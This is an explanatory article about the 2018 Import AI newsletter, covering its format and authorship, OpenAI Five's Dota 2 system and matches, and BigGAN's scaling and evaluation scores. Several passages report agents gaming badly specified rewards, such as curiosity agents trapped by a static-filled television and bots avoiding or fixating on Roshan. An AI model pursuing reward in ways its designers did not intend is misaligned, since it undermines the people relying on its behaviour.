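# The Import AI newsletter, July to September 2018: OpenAI Five, BigGAN, Chinese research and AI policy

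## The newsletter in 2018: its author, its format and its thirteen issues

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research and its consequences. Jack Clark writes it and also posts each issue on his website. From 2 July to 25 September 2018 he published thirteen issues, numbered 101 to 113. Issue 114 followed on 1 October, three days after a paper went online about BigGAN, a program that generates images.

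Clark is a former journalist. On the newsletter's current site, he says he covered distributed systems at The Register, a technology news site, then worked at Bloomberg as "the world's only neural network reporter" before joining OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. In 2018 he was OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director. His job was to explain its work to the public, and in his newsletter he commented on the work of AI laboratories, including OpenAI. He also sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a project to measure the progress and impact of AI, and said in *Import AI* that he spent a few hours a week on it. As of 2026, he is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI safety and research company, and still writes the newsletter, which has reached *Import AI 473*.

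Clark now says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. The 2018 issues only partly fit that aim. He was careful to explain why a result mattered, but he wrote for people who already knew the field's vocabulary and seldom defined terms.

### The vocabulary

A neural network is a program built from many small units in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds the results and passes a new number to the next layer. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is a constant and f is a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Nobody sets the weights by hand. In an image system, the first layer receives the pixels and the last layer gives a score to each possible label.

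Training is the search for good weights. The network produces an answer for an example, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In networks with several layers, it is hard to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Quanta Magazine (2021) dates the solution to 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the backpropagation algorithm. In the forward phase, the network infers an output. The backward phase carries the error back through the layers and assigns each weight its share. In issue 103 of *Import AI*, Clark (2018) covered a test of more brain-like alternatives and reported that backpropagation was "hard to beat".

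ImageNet is a large set of photographs that people have labelled by what they show. Researchers train a network on some of the photographs and then test how well it labels others. Because laboratories use the same photographs, they can compare their scores. Clark wrote in issue 104 that this shared standard had helped to show that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, worked on hard problems. By 2018 researchers also used ImageNet to measure how long it took, and how much it cost, to train a network to a given accuracy.

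Compute is the amount of computer processing that goes into training or running a system. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips first designed for graphics. Items in two consecutive issues show the range. In issue 106, the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University trained a standard image network on ImageNet in 6.6 minutes with 2,048 GPUs. In issue 107, the research group fast.ai and a collaborator took 18 minutes, using public cloud machines rented for about $40.

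Reinforcement learning trains a program, or "agent", without labelled answers. The agent acts in a game or a simulator and receives a number, the reward, when things go well. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, whether or not they are quite what the designers intended. Issue 109 has two examples. Researchers at Tencent AI Lab and Peking University trained an agent to follow a walking person with a camera, rewarding it roughly for keeping that person in the centre of the picture at a steady distance. Researchers at OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh rewarded agents for curiosity. These agents did well at many Atari games, but a television showing changing patterns of static could trap them, because its endless variety kept earning them reward.

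### Issue 109, piece by piece

*Import AI 109* (Clark, 2018), the issue of 27 August, contains six summaries of research papers, a job advertisement, two notes from OpenAI and a short story. It is a typical issue, except that it has no policy section.

The first summary is about an attack on object detectors, programs that find and name the things in a picture. A line between ellipses under the headline gives the angle, often as a joke. Here it reads "Some AI exploits don't have to be that fancy to be effective". The opening paragraph explains that researchers at York University and the University of Toronto pasted an extra object into the scene, or a second copy of one already there, whereas earlier attacks altered pixels too subtly for a person to notice.

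Short, labelled paragraphs follow. Under "Testing", Clark names the public detectors and photographs used. Under "Results", he reports that most of the commonly deployed systems failed when an object moved to an unusual place or overlapped another. Adding an object could also change how a detector identified things elsewhere in the picture. After the researchers added a keyboard to one scene, the detector took a partly hidden hot dog for a sandwich and a doughnut. Google's text-reading service gave two different readings of the same sign depending on where the keyboard lay. The labels let a hurried reader skip to the results and a technical reader quickly find the detectors and photographs behind them.

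Clark mainly puts his own judgement in "Why it matters", which comes near the end of most summaries. Here he calls the failures brittle and "sometimes rather stupid", and worries most about the effects at a distance, because a person looking at the same picture would not find the added object confusing. He also uses the section to complain about papers. When a team at Queen Mary University of London and a start-up built software to pick out pedestrians on one camera and find them again on another, Clark called such systems "essential inputs to a digital surveillance state" and wished that the paper had acknowledged this. The separation between report and opinion is useful but not strict, since he also makes asides in the other paragraphs.

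An item ends with "Read more", followed by the paper's title and a link to it. Readers sometimes have reason to check the source, because Clark put the newsletter together every week alongside his job at OpenAI, and mistakes got through. In issue 109 he refers readers to "Import AI 206" for a drone he had described in issue 107, and to issue 107 for a lecture he had covered in issue 108. The web address of Clark's *Import AI* 104 (2018) contains the number 204. The headlines are the least reliable part of an issue, and one contains a more serious error. The headline on the Tencent item in issue 106 describes a network that trains in four minutes and reaches 75% accuracy, but according to the text below it, the network that trained in four minutes reached 58.7%, and the one that passed 75% took 6.6 minutes.

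"OpenAI Bits & Pieces" carries news from Clark's employer. In issue 109 it had a few lines on two defeats for OpenAI Five, the company's team of Dota 2-playing networks, and a paragraph on the curiosity paper. The items are short and mostly link to OpenAI's own blog. None of them in these issues has a "Why it matters" note, so Clark comments least in this slot, although it covers the work he knew best.

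The issue closes with "Tech Tales", a very short science fiction story. In "Art Show", two onlookers watch machines bid against each other for a few petabytes of data in which people can find no pattern. Part of the data is a burst from a quasar, and part comes from atomic clocks. The humans cannot tell whether it is art, and they suspect a joke. After the story Clark lists "Things that inspired this story", among them glitch video art and untuned televisions, which recall the television in the curiosity paper a few lines above. In other issues he lists technical problems directly, such as badly specified rewards (issue 107) or bad data (issue 106). Fiction let Clark take an idea a long way without forecasting anything, and readers can see from the list which idea it was.

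### The issues and their dates

Clark's archive pages show no dates, but seven of the fourteen issues, from Clark's *Import AI* 101 (2018) to *Import AI* 114, have dates in their web addresses. Reposts on another site give dates for two more, 9 July for Clark's *Import AI* 102 (2018) and 10 September for *Import AI* 111 (2018). The remaining five dates, marked with an asterisk in the table, are unconfirmed and based on the assumption that Clark published on Monday, as he usually did.

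| Issue | Date in 2018 | Main subjects | Policy section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 July | Robots that grasp tools; a face-recognition firm that refuses police customers; game levels that grow harder as an agent learns | Yes |
| 102 | 9 July (repost) | Image systems and corrupted pictures; military and civilian AI at Tsinghua University; DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents | Yes |
| 103 | 16 July | Alternatives to backpropagation; robots that imagine goals; Microsoft's call for rules on face recognition | Yes |
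| 104 | 23 July | Robot data from Airbnb homes; lip-reading by machine; a public set of medical scans | Yes |
| 105 | 30 July | A proposal that researchers disclose possible harms; blurred images; predicting the winner in Dota 2 | Yes |
| 106 | 6 August* | Tencent's fast ImageNet training; labelled driving data; networks that count | Yes |
| 107 | 13 August* | ImageNet training for $40; courteous self-driving cars; a search for a successor to backpropagation | Yes |
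| 108 | 20 August* | Language learning from fake sentences; warehouse robots from China; automated network design | No |
| 109 | 27 August | Fooled object detectors; tracking people; robots exposed on the internet; OpenAI Five's defeats | No |
| 110 | 3 September* | Indoor navigation data; drones that film; UN talks on autonomous weapons | No |
| 111 | 10 September (repost) | Disguised malicious network traffic; fast training for translation; medieval graffiti | Yes |
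| 112 | 17 September* | Captions that name absent objects; a million furniture models; learning many Atari games at once | Yes |
| 113 | 25 September | Commercial satellite imagery; robot benchmarks; Tencent's StarCraft II programs | Yes |
| 114 | 1 October | BigGAN; US lawmakers on a national AI strategy; multi-step question answering | Yes |

Robots, drones and computer vision make up much of the list. There was no famous result in most weeks, and Clark covered a new dataset or a navigation test the same way he covered work from the largest laboratories.

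### Who wrote what, and with what interests

Every issue carries the byline "By Jack Clark", but Matthew van der Merwe wrote a section of ten of the thirteen issues from July to September, under the heading "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe". Clark introduced him as a reader who had offered to write about policy. Clark said that he lightly edited the text, and added, "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me". The ten sections contain 32 items, ranging from one in issue 113 to five in issue 105. Their subjects include Google's plans for a censored search engine in China, the Pentagon's new AI centre and the national strategies of Germany and Britain.

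Anyone quoting the newsletter on policy therefore needs to check the section heading, because "I" in the policy section means van der Merwe. He relied on Google Translate for a German government paper in issue 104, and wrote in issue 113 that he was "not convinced" smaller countries would overtake the United States and China in military AI. Clark could sign his own additions to the section, as he did in *Import AI 119* with a "Note from Jack" on European regulation. He edited the section lightly and is responsible for publishing it, but that does not mean he shared van der Merwe's opinions.

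Clark also wrote about policy under his own name, among the research summaries. He wrote the piece on Tsinghua University in issue 102. In a piece in issue 105 of *Import AI*, Clark (2018) uses his word "omni-use" for technology that serves many purposes, including harmful ones. He also covered the UN talks on autonomous weapons in issue 110, one of the three issues without van der Merwe.

Some issues carried advertising. Issue 105 had a notice labeled "Sponsored" for an AI conference in San Francisco, with 20% off most passes for readers who used the code IMPORTAI20. Issue 102 had a similar notice for JupyterCon, a conference in New York about programming notebooks, with the same code but no label.

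Clark was fairly open, if informal, about his own connections. In issue 108 he urged everyone to watch a lecture on computer security by James Mickens and disclosed, under the words "Bias alert", that Mickens had advised a programme Clark attended at Harvard and MIT. In issue 114 he reported that a House subcommittee wanted a national AI strategy, and noted that he had testified at one of its three hearings. A few lines later he mentioned the subcommittee's approval of the AI Index without saying that he sat on the Index's steering committee, though regular readers could have known this from the job advertisement five weeks earlier.

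Clark usually signals his connection to OpenAI with a pronoun. He writes "we" and "our" about the Dota 2 project and the curiosity research, which readers will understand if they know he worked there. The signal is easier to miss when OpenAI appears in an ordinary summary. In *Import AI 113*, Clark described a set of robot tests from the start-up Kindred and objected that they were very simple compared with controlling a robot hand that OpenAI had recently trained. The objection may well be fair, since the hand has five fingers to control and Kindred's machines have far fewer moving parts. But the only hint that Clark worked for OpenAI is the word "us", in a clause about how its method "let us train a robot".

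## OpenAI Five at The International: the system, the matches and the coverage

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players fight across a square map. Each player controls one "hero", chosen before the start from more than a hundred. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", a building in the other team's base. Small units called creeps march towards each base, past defensive towers, and attack whatever they meet. Players earn gold by killing creeps and heroes and destroying buildings, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger. Each team can see only the ground near its own units and buildings. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI hoped to beat a team of top professionals at The International, the yearly championship, which took place in Vancouver in August 2018.

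### What each network received and chose

OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five on 25 June as a team of five neural networks, one for each hero. The game ran at 30 frames a second and the networks acted on every fourth frame, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. A whole game took about 20,000 steps. At each step, a network received about 20,000 numbers through the game's bot interface, including the positions, health and items of the units its team could see. The networks did not use the screen image, and OpenAI estimated that rendering the frames would have taken thousands of GPUs.

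The network output eight numbers, which determined things such as which action to take, how long to delay it and where to aim it on a grid around a unit. OpenAI counted 170,000 possible actions for each hero, of which about 1,000 were valid at a typical moment, compared with about 35 for a chess player.

Much of the map is hidden, so playing well requires memory. Each network therefore had a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer of 1,024 units, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. Training determines what the layer keeps and what it overwrites. The heroes could not send each other messages. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that all five networks in the final system were copies with identical weights, and that an extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled.

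OpenAI's staff wrote fixed rules for some decisions instead of leaving them to the networks. These rules covered buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and steering the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

### Self-play, PPO and the reward

OpenAI Five learned from self-play, starting with random weights and no recordings of human games. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older versions, which kept it from forgetting how to beat strategies it had stopped using. At first the heroes wandered about. After several hours of training they collected gold from creeps, and after several days they used basic human strategies.

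Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, but the learner never meets a human. In March 2017 an early OpenAI bot beat other bots but got confused against people, so the team began randomly varying the health, speed and starting level of units during training. The bot then started to beat humans. Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, which draws on interviews with the team, describes one side effect of this method, involving Roshan, a powerful monster that yields a large reward. The bots avoided Roshan because it killed them. OpenAI randomised Roshan's health so that it was sometimes weak, and the bots then wasted time checking on it.

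To turn these games into better weights, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the program's behaviour. Besides choosing an action, the network estimates how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the estimate, training makes it more likely. A very large change on the strength of one batch of games could wreck skills the network already has, so PPO compares the action's new probability with its old one. If r is the new probability divided by the old, and A is the amount by which the result beat the estimate, training raises the average of

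min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Berner and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the network used to retreat in some situation 10% of the time, and retreating went well. Raising the figure to 12% earns full credit. Beyond 12% the formula gives no more, so that batch of games supplies no reason to go further.

A win or a loss comes only once, after 20,000 steps, and gives little information about which steps mattered. OpenAI therefore also based the reward on things that human players watch. In the version that Berner and colleagues published, every hero received 5 points for a win, lost 1 point for its own death and gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold. The program subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain from the same events. It also multiplied everything except the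 final result by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes grow so strong late in a game that the last minutes would otherwise have dominated the learning.

OpenAI also had to decide whether a hero should work for itself or for the team. It called the setting "team spirit", written τ:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average.

If one hero earns 5 points and the others earn nothing, then at τ = 0 it keeps all 5. At τ = 0.5 it gets 3 and each teammate gets 0.5, and at τ = 1 each hero gets 1. Training began with a low τ so that each hero received a clear signal about its own fighting, and τ was then raised towards 1.

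In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a version without this shaping, rewarding it only for wins and losses. It learned much more slowly but still consistently beat a bot that OpenAI had programmed by hand.

### How far ahead it planned

Dota 2 often asks players to give up gold now for a tower later. How readily OpenAI Five would do that depended on a discount factor, γ (gamma). A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. Its half-life is the number of steps at which that share falls to one half:

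γⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln γ.

During the run described in the June post, OpenAI gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. For 0.998, the formula gives a half-life of −0.6931 / −0.002002, or 346 steps, which is 46 seconds at 0.133 seconds a step. For 0.9997, it gives 2,310 steps, or 308 seconds, a little over five minutes. Both agree with the half-lives OpenAI published. This small increase in γ gives distant rewards much more weight. A tower that will fall in five minutes, 2,250 steps away, counts for about 1% of its value with γ at 0.998 and about 51% with γ at 0.9997. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

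Berner and colleagues define the horizon differently, as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which gives 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes for the same two settings. The two measures are easy to confuse. In August 2018 the pseudonymous writer gwern linked to a tweet by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and reported that the value of rewards now halved over 14 minutes. The longest horizon the 2019 paper gives for OpenAI Five's own training is also 14 minutes (840 seconds), but by the paper's definition that means a half-life of just under ten minutes.

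In June, OpenAI Five trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, playing 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day. OpenAI said it had expected such long games to require fundamentally new methods, but now believed that researchers had underestimated existing algorithms.

### The matches

The June version of OpenAI Five had beaten amateur and semi-professional teams at a simplified game in which both sides used the same five heroes. In July OpenAI announced a harder test with a choice of 18 heroes. It also added the monster Roshan and wards, which are items that let a team see distant parts of the map. OpenAI increased the bots' reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds.

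The test took place in San Francisco on 5 August against five players from the top 0.05%, four of them former or current professionals. OpenAI (2018) also revealed that the program could now draft, picking heroes in turn against an opponent. The network already estimated its chance of winning throughout a game, so the team computed that estimate for the first frame of all 11 million possible match-ups and searched for the best pick. After the first draft the estimate was 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. OpenAI Five won the first two games, each in under 25 minutes. For the third, OpenAI let the audience pick the bots' heroes, and they deliberately chose badly. The estimate began at 2.9% and rose at one point to 17%, but the bots lost.

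OpenAI Five played its first game in Vancouver on Wednesday 22 August against paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team already eliminated from the tournament. The next day it played five Chinese stars who had won an average of about $1 million each. It lost both games. The table gives its main matches as Berner and colleagues list them, with lengths in minutes and seconds.

| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Lengths | Conditions |
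|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and ex-professionals | Won 2, lost 1 | 21:38, 24:56, 35:47 | Draft (by the audience in game 3); several couriers |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | Won 1, lost 2 | 17:00, 48:46, 38:55 | Draft; several couriers |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost | 52:29 | Set line-ups; one courier |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese stars | Lost | 45:44 | Set line-ups; one courier |
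| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | Won 3 | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | Vancouver line-ups, then a draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | Won 4 | 24:29 to 27:36 | Vancouver line-ups, a draft, then identical teams |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | Won 3 | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | Draft |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, world champions | Won 2 | 38:18, 20:51 | Draft |

OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), posted on 23 August, lists three differences from the San Francisco match. The opponents were much better. A third party had chosen the line-ups, so the program lost the advantage of its draft. OpenAI had also removed what it called the last major restriction separating the bots' game from "Real Dota".

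That restriction concerned couriers. In San Francisco each hero had its own unkillable courier. The couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, so the bots could keep attacking when a team would normally have had to return to base to recover. In Vancouver each team shared one courier, which could be killed. Berner and colleagues date the switch to 18 August, four days before the first game and one day after OpenAI moved the system to a new version of Dota 2. In the same entry they say that some "cheating" observations were removed. Elsewhere in the paper the word refers to information that a human player could not see. If it means the same here, the bots had such information in San Francisco.

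The pool was still limited to 18 of more than a hundred heroes, so "last major restriction" was a generous description. OpenAI had written in June that a limited pool made the game very different from Dota at the highest level.

### What the newsletter told its readers

Most of *Import AI*'s coverage of the project was brief. Issue 101, a week after the June post, had one sentence and a link. Issue 104 announced the San Francisco match in a sentence or two and pointed readers to an interview in which Mike Cook, a games AI researcher, discussed OpenAI Five. Issue 114, on 1 October, mentioned a Vice documentary about the project.

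The most useful item, in issue 103, was about *Aliens: Colonial Marines*, an old game in which one misspelt name had disabled much of the enemies' behaviour. Clark added that in OpenAI's Dota project "performance dramatically increase[d]" once the team fixed bugs that had never caused a crash. The June post describes one such bug, which gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. A learning system can train around a mistake like that and still beat good players, so nobody notices. Clark presented this as a general lesson about AI, in an ordinary summary outside the slot for company news.

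In issue 105, six days before the San Francisco match, Clark described a program that predicted the winners of Dota 2 games, trained on more than 100,000 recorded matches. He said that companies were experimenting with such games, but did not mention the coming match or that his employer was one of those companies.

The archived issues 106, 107 and 108 do not mention the win on 5 August. Issue 109 reports the two defeats almost entirely in the words of OpenAI's post, from the opening claim that the bots kept "a good chance of winning for the first 20-35 minutes" to the list of three differences. Clark left "17 days ago" unchanged, though it was correct when the bots played paiN Gaming and wrong by five days on 27 August. He added only a line saying that work would continue.

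The missing win is evidence against the idea that he used the newsletter to advertise OpenAI. Someone doing that would hardly skip the victory and print the defeats. But the defeats were the one Dota result of the quarter that needed explaining, and he covered them with a company statement under his byline instead of an independent judgement. The statement omitted the opponents' names, the restriction that had been lifted, and OpenAI's own view of what went wrong. He may have helped write the original wording, since OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the June post and the 2019 paper thanks him for help with communication and writing.

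### Why the bots lost

OpenAI attributed the defeats to too little training, remaining bugs and the parts of the system that still ran on hand-written rules. It did not blame the courier change, though it expected the change to weaken the bots for a time. Synced, however, reported that the change had degraded performance, and quoted the OpenAI researcher Susan Zhang on the shortage of training time.

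The private games against Team Secret, a strong professional team, support OpenAI on this point. On 9 August the bots still had their extra couriers and their draft, but they lost two of the three games. OpenAI left those games out of its August post. The losses also make the defeats in Vancouver less surprising. Brockman told The Verge that an internal poll of staff had put the chance of winning below 50%.

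PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* (2018) focused more on how the bots played. It reported that they reacted to sudden events faster than any human could and usually kept pace on kills. But they fell behind when they had to roam the map and take objectives, and they very rarely matched the humans on gold. They lost despite severe limits on heroes and items.

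Berner and colleagues put the final system's average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, against about 250 for a typical human, so speed alone gave it a modest edge. The networks had a larger advantage because they received everything visible to their team at once, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Synced listed odd item choices among the bots' mistakes, but those came from OpenAI's scripts.

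Commenting after the second game, Gwern saw "patchy understanding, inexplicable blindspots", poor use of the reward for killing Roshan, and perhaps no grasp of the harm in losing the barracks, which makes the enemy's creeps much stronger. Another commenter in the thread described a moment about 40 minutes in when all five bots were alive but only one human was. The bots could have marched together on the barracks, but two of them chased a single hero in the opposite direction, and the humans had time to return to the fight. A half-life of several minutes makes long plans worth learning, but doesn't guarantee that a network will learn them.

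The "20–35 minutes" claim, which Clark repeated, is also questionable because it presumably rests on human judgement. Brockman said the network's estimate of its chance of winning had become unreliable, probably because OpenAI had stopped training that part. Gwern also thought the second game was close early on, while the commenter who described the chase thought the Chinese team was in control for most of the middle and end.

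### The rematch with the professionals

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It had already beaten professional teams in private, but OpenAI (2019) called this the first time an AI had beaten esports professionals on a livestream. According to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*, Brockman said the system had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota.

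In August, Gwern wondered whether more training would remove the blind spots or only replace them with others, though he gave the bots decent odds of winning the following year. OpenAI kept PPO and self-play and made nearly everything larger. Three days after the second defeat, it doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, increasing the network from 44 million to 157 million weights. OpenAI measures training in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. It estimated that the San Francisco version had used 35 petaflop/s-days and the version that beat OG had used 770, about 22 times as many.

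Berner and colleagues credit this scale, together with a technique they call surgery, which carries the old weights over into a new network. Dota 2 and the network both changed often, and retraining from scratch each time would have taken far too much compute. To add an input, the team set its weights to zero so that the network behaved exactly as before, then trained it to use the new information. OpenAI performed surgery more than twenty times in ten months. However, the resulting system was weaker than one the team trained from scratch on the final version of the game. That network needed two months and about a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the system that had beaten OG.

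The paper supports its case for scale with experiments on parts of the system. Processing eight times as much data per update made early training about 2.5 times as fast, and lengthening the horizon of an already skilled network to between 6 and 12 minutes made it win more often. No experiment changed one thing at a time in the August version, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the larger network, the longer training, the longer horizon or the fixes.

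The conditions had also shifted back in the bots' favour. Against OG, the bots again drafted their heroes, from a pool of 17 whose balance the professionals did not know well. After OG's first pick in the opening game, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. Drafting can't be the whole explanation, because in October the bots had beaten Team Lithium twice with the line-ups from Vancouver.

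OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, partly to find out whether unusual play could beat it reliably. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that counted as wins because the humans abandoned them. Excluding those, it won 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

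## BigGAN and the argument about scale

The BigGAN paper went online on 28 September 2018, and Clark covered it in issue 114 on 1 October without naming its authors or their employers. The authors had submitted it to the International Conference on Learning Representations, whose reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them, and Clark said he would avoid guessing which organisations were behind such papers. According to Synced's *BigGAN*, Andrew Brock of Heriot-Watt University did the work as an intern at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, with Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan of DeepMind.

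### How a GAN learns to make images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained with opposing objectives. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator receives both generated images and real photographs, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to rate photographs higher and generated images lower, and adjusting the generator so that its images get higher ratings. Backpropagation through both networks determines how to change the generator's weights to raise those ratings, so nobody has to define what makes a good picture.

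In the original version of the method, the discriminator D tries to raise the following quantity and the generator G tries to lower it:

average of log D(x) over photographs x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z.

Suppose the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.2. The formula's two terms are then −0.11 and −0.22, close to the maximum of zero. If the generator improves until its fake gets 0.8, the second term drops to −1.61. BigGAN used a variant of this formula and updated the discriminator twice for every update of the generator. Its generator also received a label, so a user could ask for a particular breed of dog or a cheeseburger.

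### What BigGAN changed

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, started from an existing system, SA-GAN, and mostly made it bigger. They raised the batch size, the number of training examples processed before each update, from 256 to 2,048. They suspected that larger batches helped because each one covered more of the variety in ImageNet. They also made every layer 50% wider, which roughly doubled the number of weights. Overall, their models had two to four times as many weights as earlier ones.

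Two smaller changes concerned the generator's inputs. Earlier networks stored separate settings for each category at each layer, whereas BigGAN stored one list of numbers per category, from which every layer calculated its own settings. This sped up training by 37%, measured in updates. BigGAN also split the random numbers in z into chunks and fed them to different levels of the generator, so that they could directly influence both the overall layout and the fine detail.

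The truncation trick applies only after training. During training, each number in z comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To make images, the user redraws any number further from zero than a chosen threshold. The smallest BigGAN had 120 numbers in z. At a threshold of 2 the user redraws about five of them, and at 0.5, the setting for many of the paper's sample images, about 74. Truncation improves individual images but also makes them more alike. The BigGAN paper called the gain remarkable. Adrian Colyer's blog summary, *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis*, attributes it to the generator having been trained most on numbers near zero.

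Some large models produced garish, saturated images when given truncated inputs. Orthogonal regularization made this less likely. It adds a penalty to the training objective,

R = β‖WᵀW ⊙ (1 − I)‖²,

where W holds a layer's weights, arranged in columns called filters. WᵀW measures the overlap between every pair of filters, and the factor (1 − I) removes each filter's overlap with itself. The penalty, with β set to 0.0001, therefore pushes the filters in a layer to differ from one another, which makes the generator respond more smoothly to its inputs. Truncation worked on 16% of models without the penalty and on 60% with it.

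### Why the authors stopped training early

At this size, training eventually collapsed. Brock and colleagues looked for warning signs and found the clearest in the singular values of the weights, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input. In a few of the generator's layers, the largest singular value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Capping it prevented the explosion, but training still collapsed.

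Penalizing the discriminator for sharp changes in its output after small changes to a photograph kept training stable, but at the usual strength the penalty cut the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, by 45%. The weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse still lowered it by 20%. Letting the collapse happen and using weights saved shortly before it gave better results.

A shortage of data may have contributed to the instability. The discriminator classified over 98% of its training images correctly but only 50–55% of photographs held back from training, no better than guessing, so it had memorised the training set. Models trained on a collection of 292 million images stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates. The generator did not seem to be copying training photographs, since those closest to its images looked clearly different.

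### The two scores

Both of the paper's scores depend on Inception, a network trained to label photographs. For an image x, Inception gives each label y a probability p(y|x). Let p(y) be the average of those probabilities over all the generated images. The Inception Score is

IS = exp( average over x of Σ p(y|x) log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] ),

where the sum runs over all labels. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many labels. With 1,000 labels, a generator whose images were all unmistakable and evenly spread would score 1,000. One whose images all got the same probabilities would score 1.

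The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones. Inception turns each image into a list of features, and for each set of images the researcher calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

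The table shows how the scores changed at 128 × 128 pixels, before any truncation. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| System | Inception Score | FID | Updates before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN, batch size 256 | 52.52 | 18.65 | Stable to 1,000,000 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 76.85 | 12.39 | 732,000 |
| Layers 50% wider | 92.98 | 9.54 | 295,000 |
| Shared class information | 94.94 | 9.18 | 185,000 |
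| z fed to several layers | 98.76 | 8.73 | 152,000 |
| Orthogonal regularization | 99.31 | 8.51 | 165,000 |

Larger batches and wider layers account for about 86% of the rise in the Inception Score. Truncation then raised the score from about 99 to 166.3, with an FID of 9.6. These results come from the first version of the paper, and Synced reported them. The second version gives an Inception Score of 166.5 and an FID of 7.4 for a new model, BigGAN-deep, which had four times as many layers as the original but only about half the weights (85 million against 158 million).

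BigGAN's Inception Score of 166 matches that of real ImageNet photographs that Inception had not trained on because the researchers chose the truncation setting that produced the match. The score is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the FID at that setting, which was roughly half of SA-GAN's. With stronger truncation, the original BigGAN reached an Inception Score of 206, well above real photographs, but its FID worsened to 25.

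A generator that made one perfect picture per category would get an excellent Inception Score, because the score doesn't measure variety within a category. FID penalises missing variety, but it compares only means and covariances. Neither score can detect copied training images or measure whether generated images would fool a person.

### Clark's "semantic dial"

Clark quoted neither score. He correctly described the larger networks and batches, the instability, and the loss of performance that came with curing it. He also quoted the paper's claim of "fine-grained control" over variety and fidelity, but misunderstood it. He told readers they could prioritise certain pictures in training, such as ones with ponds of various sizes, to adjust the size of the pond in the output. He called this a "semantic dial" and thought it would be useful for making fakes to order.

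Truncation has one setting, which makes everything in an image more typical at once, and it involves no choice of training pictures. Some of the random numbers, called z, affect recognisable features. In the BigGAN paper, the pose often stayed the same when the category changed but z was kept fixed. But a user can't learn from the method which numbers would enlarge a pond. A forger could choose the category, generate many images and keep the best.

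Clark's headline was "Computers can now generate (some) fake images that are indistinguishable from real ones". He noted in the text that the samples were "cherry-picked" and that a forger would need patience and suitable data. Cherry-picking does not rule out a claim about some images, since a forger can also choose the best samples. But the authors had not tested whether people could tell the images apart, so "indistinguishable" was Clark's own impression. They wrote that dogs were much easier to generate than crowds or human faces, in which viewers notice small errors. Colyer pointed out a slightly wrong butterfly and a burger whose lettuce turned into melted cheese. "Photoreal" would have been a fair description of the best dog images, but the headline did not indicate that people were among the hard cases.

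### Big computers and small ones

Clark was most interested in BigGAN's simplicity. Its makers took existing techniques, scaled them up and fixed what broke. He compared it with reinforcement learning, where DeepMind and OpenAI were running simple algorithms such as PPO at ever larger scale, as in OpenAI Five. Because he respected the blind review, readers could not tell that BigGAN was also DeepMind's work, and that his examples therefore came from fewer independent labs than it seemed. He also left out the hardware, which would have helped his argument about scale. Training used 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips and took 24 to 48 hours in most runs.

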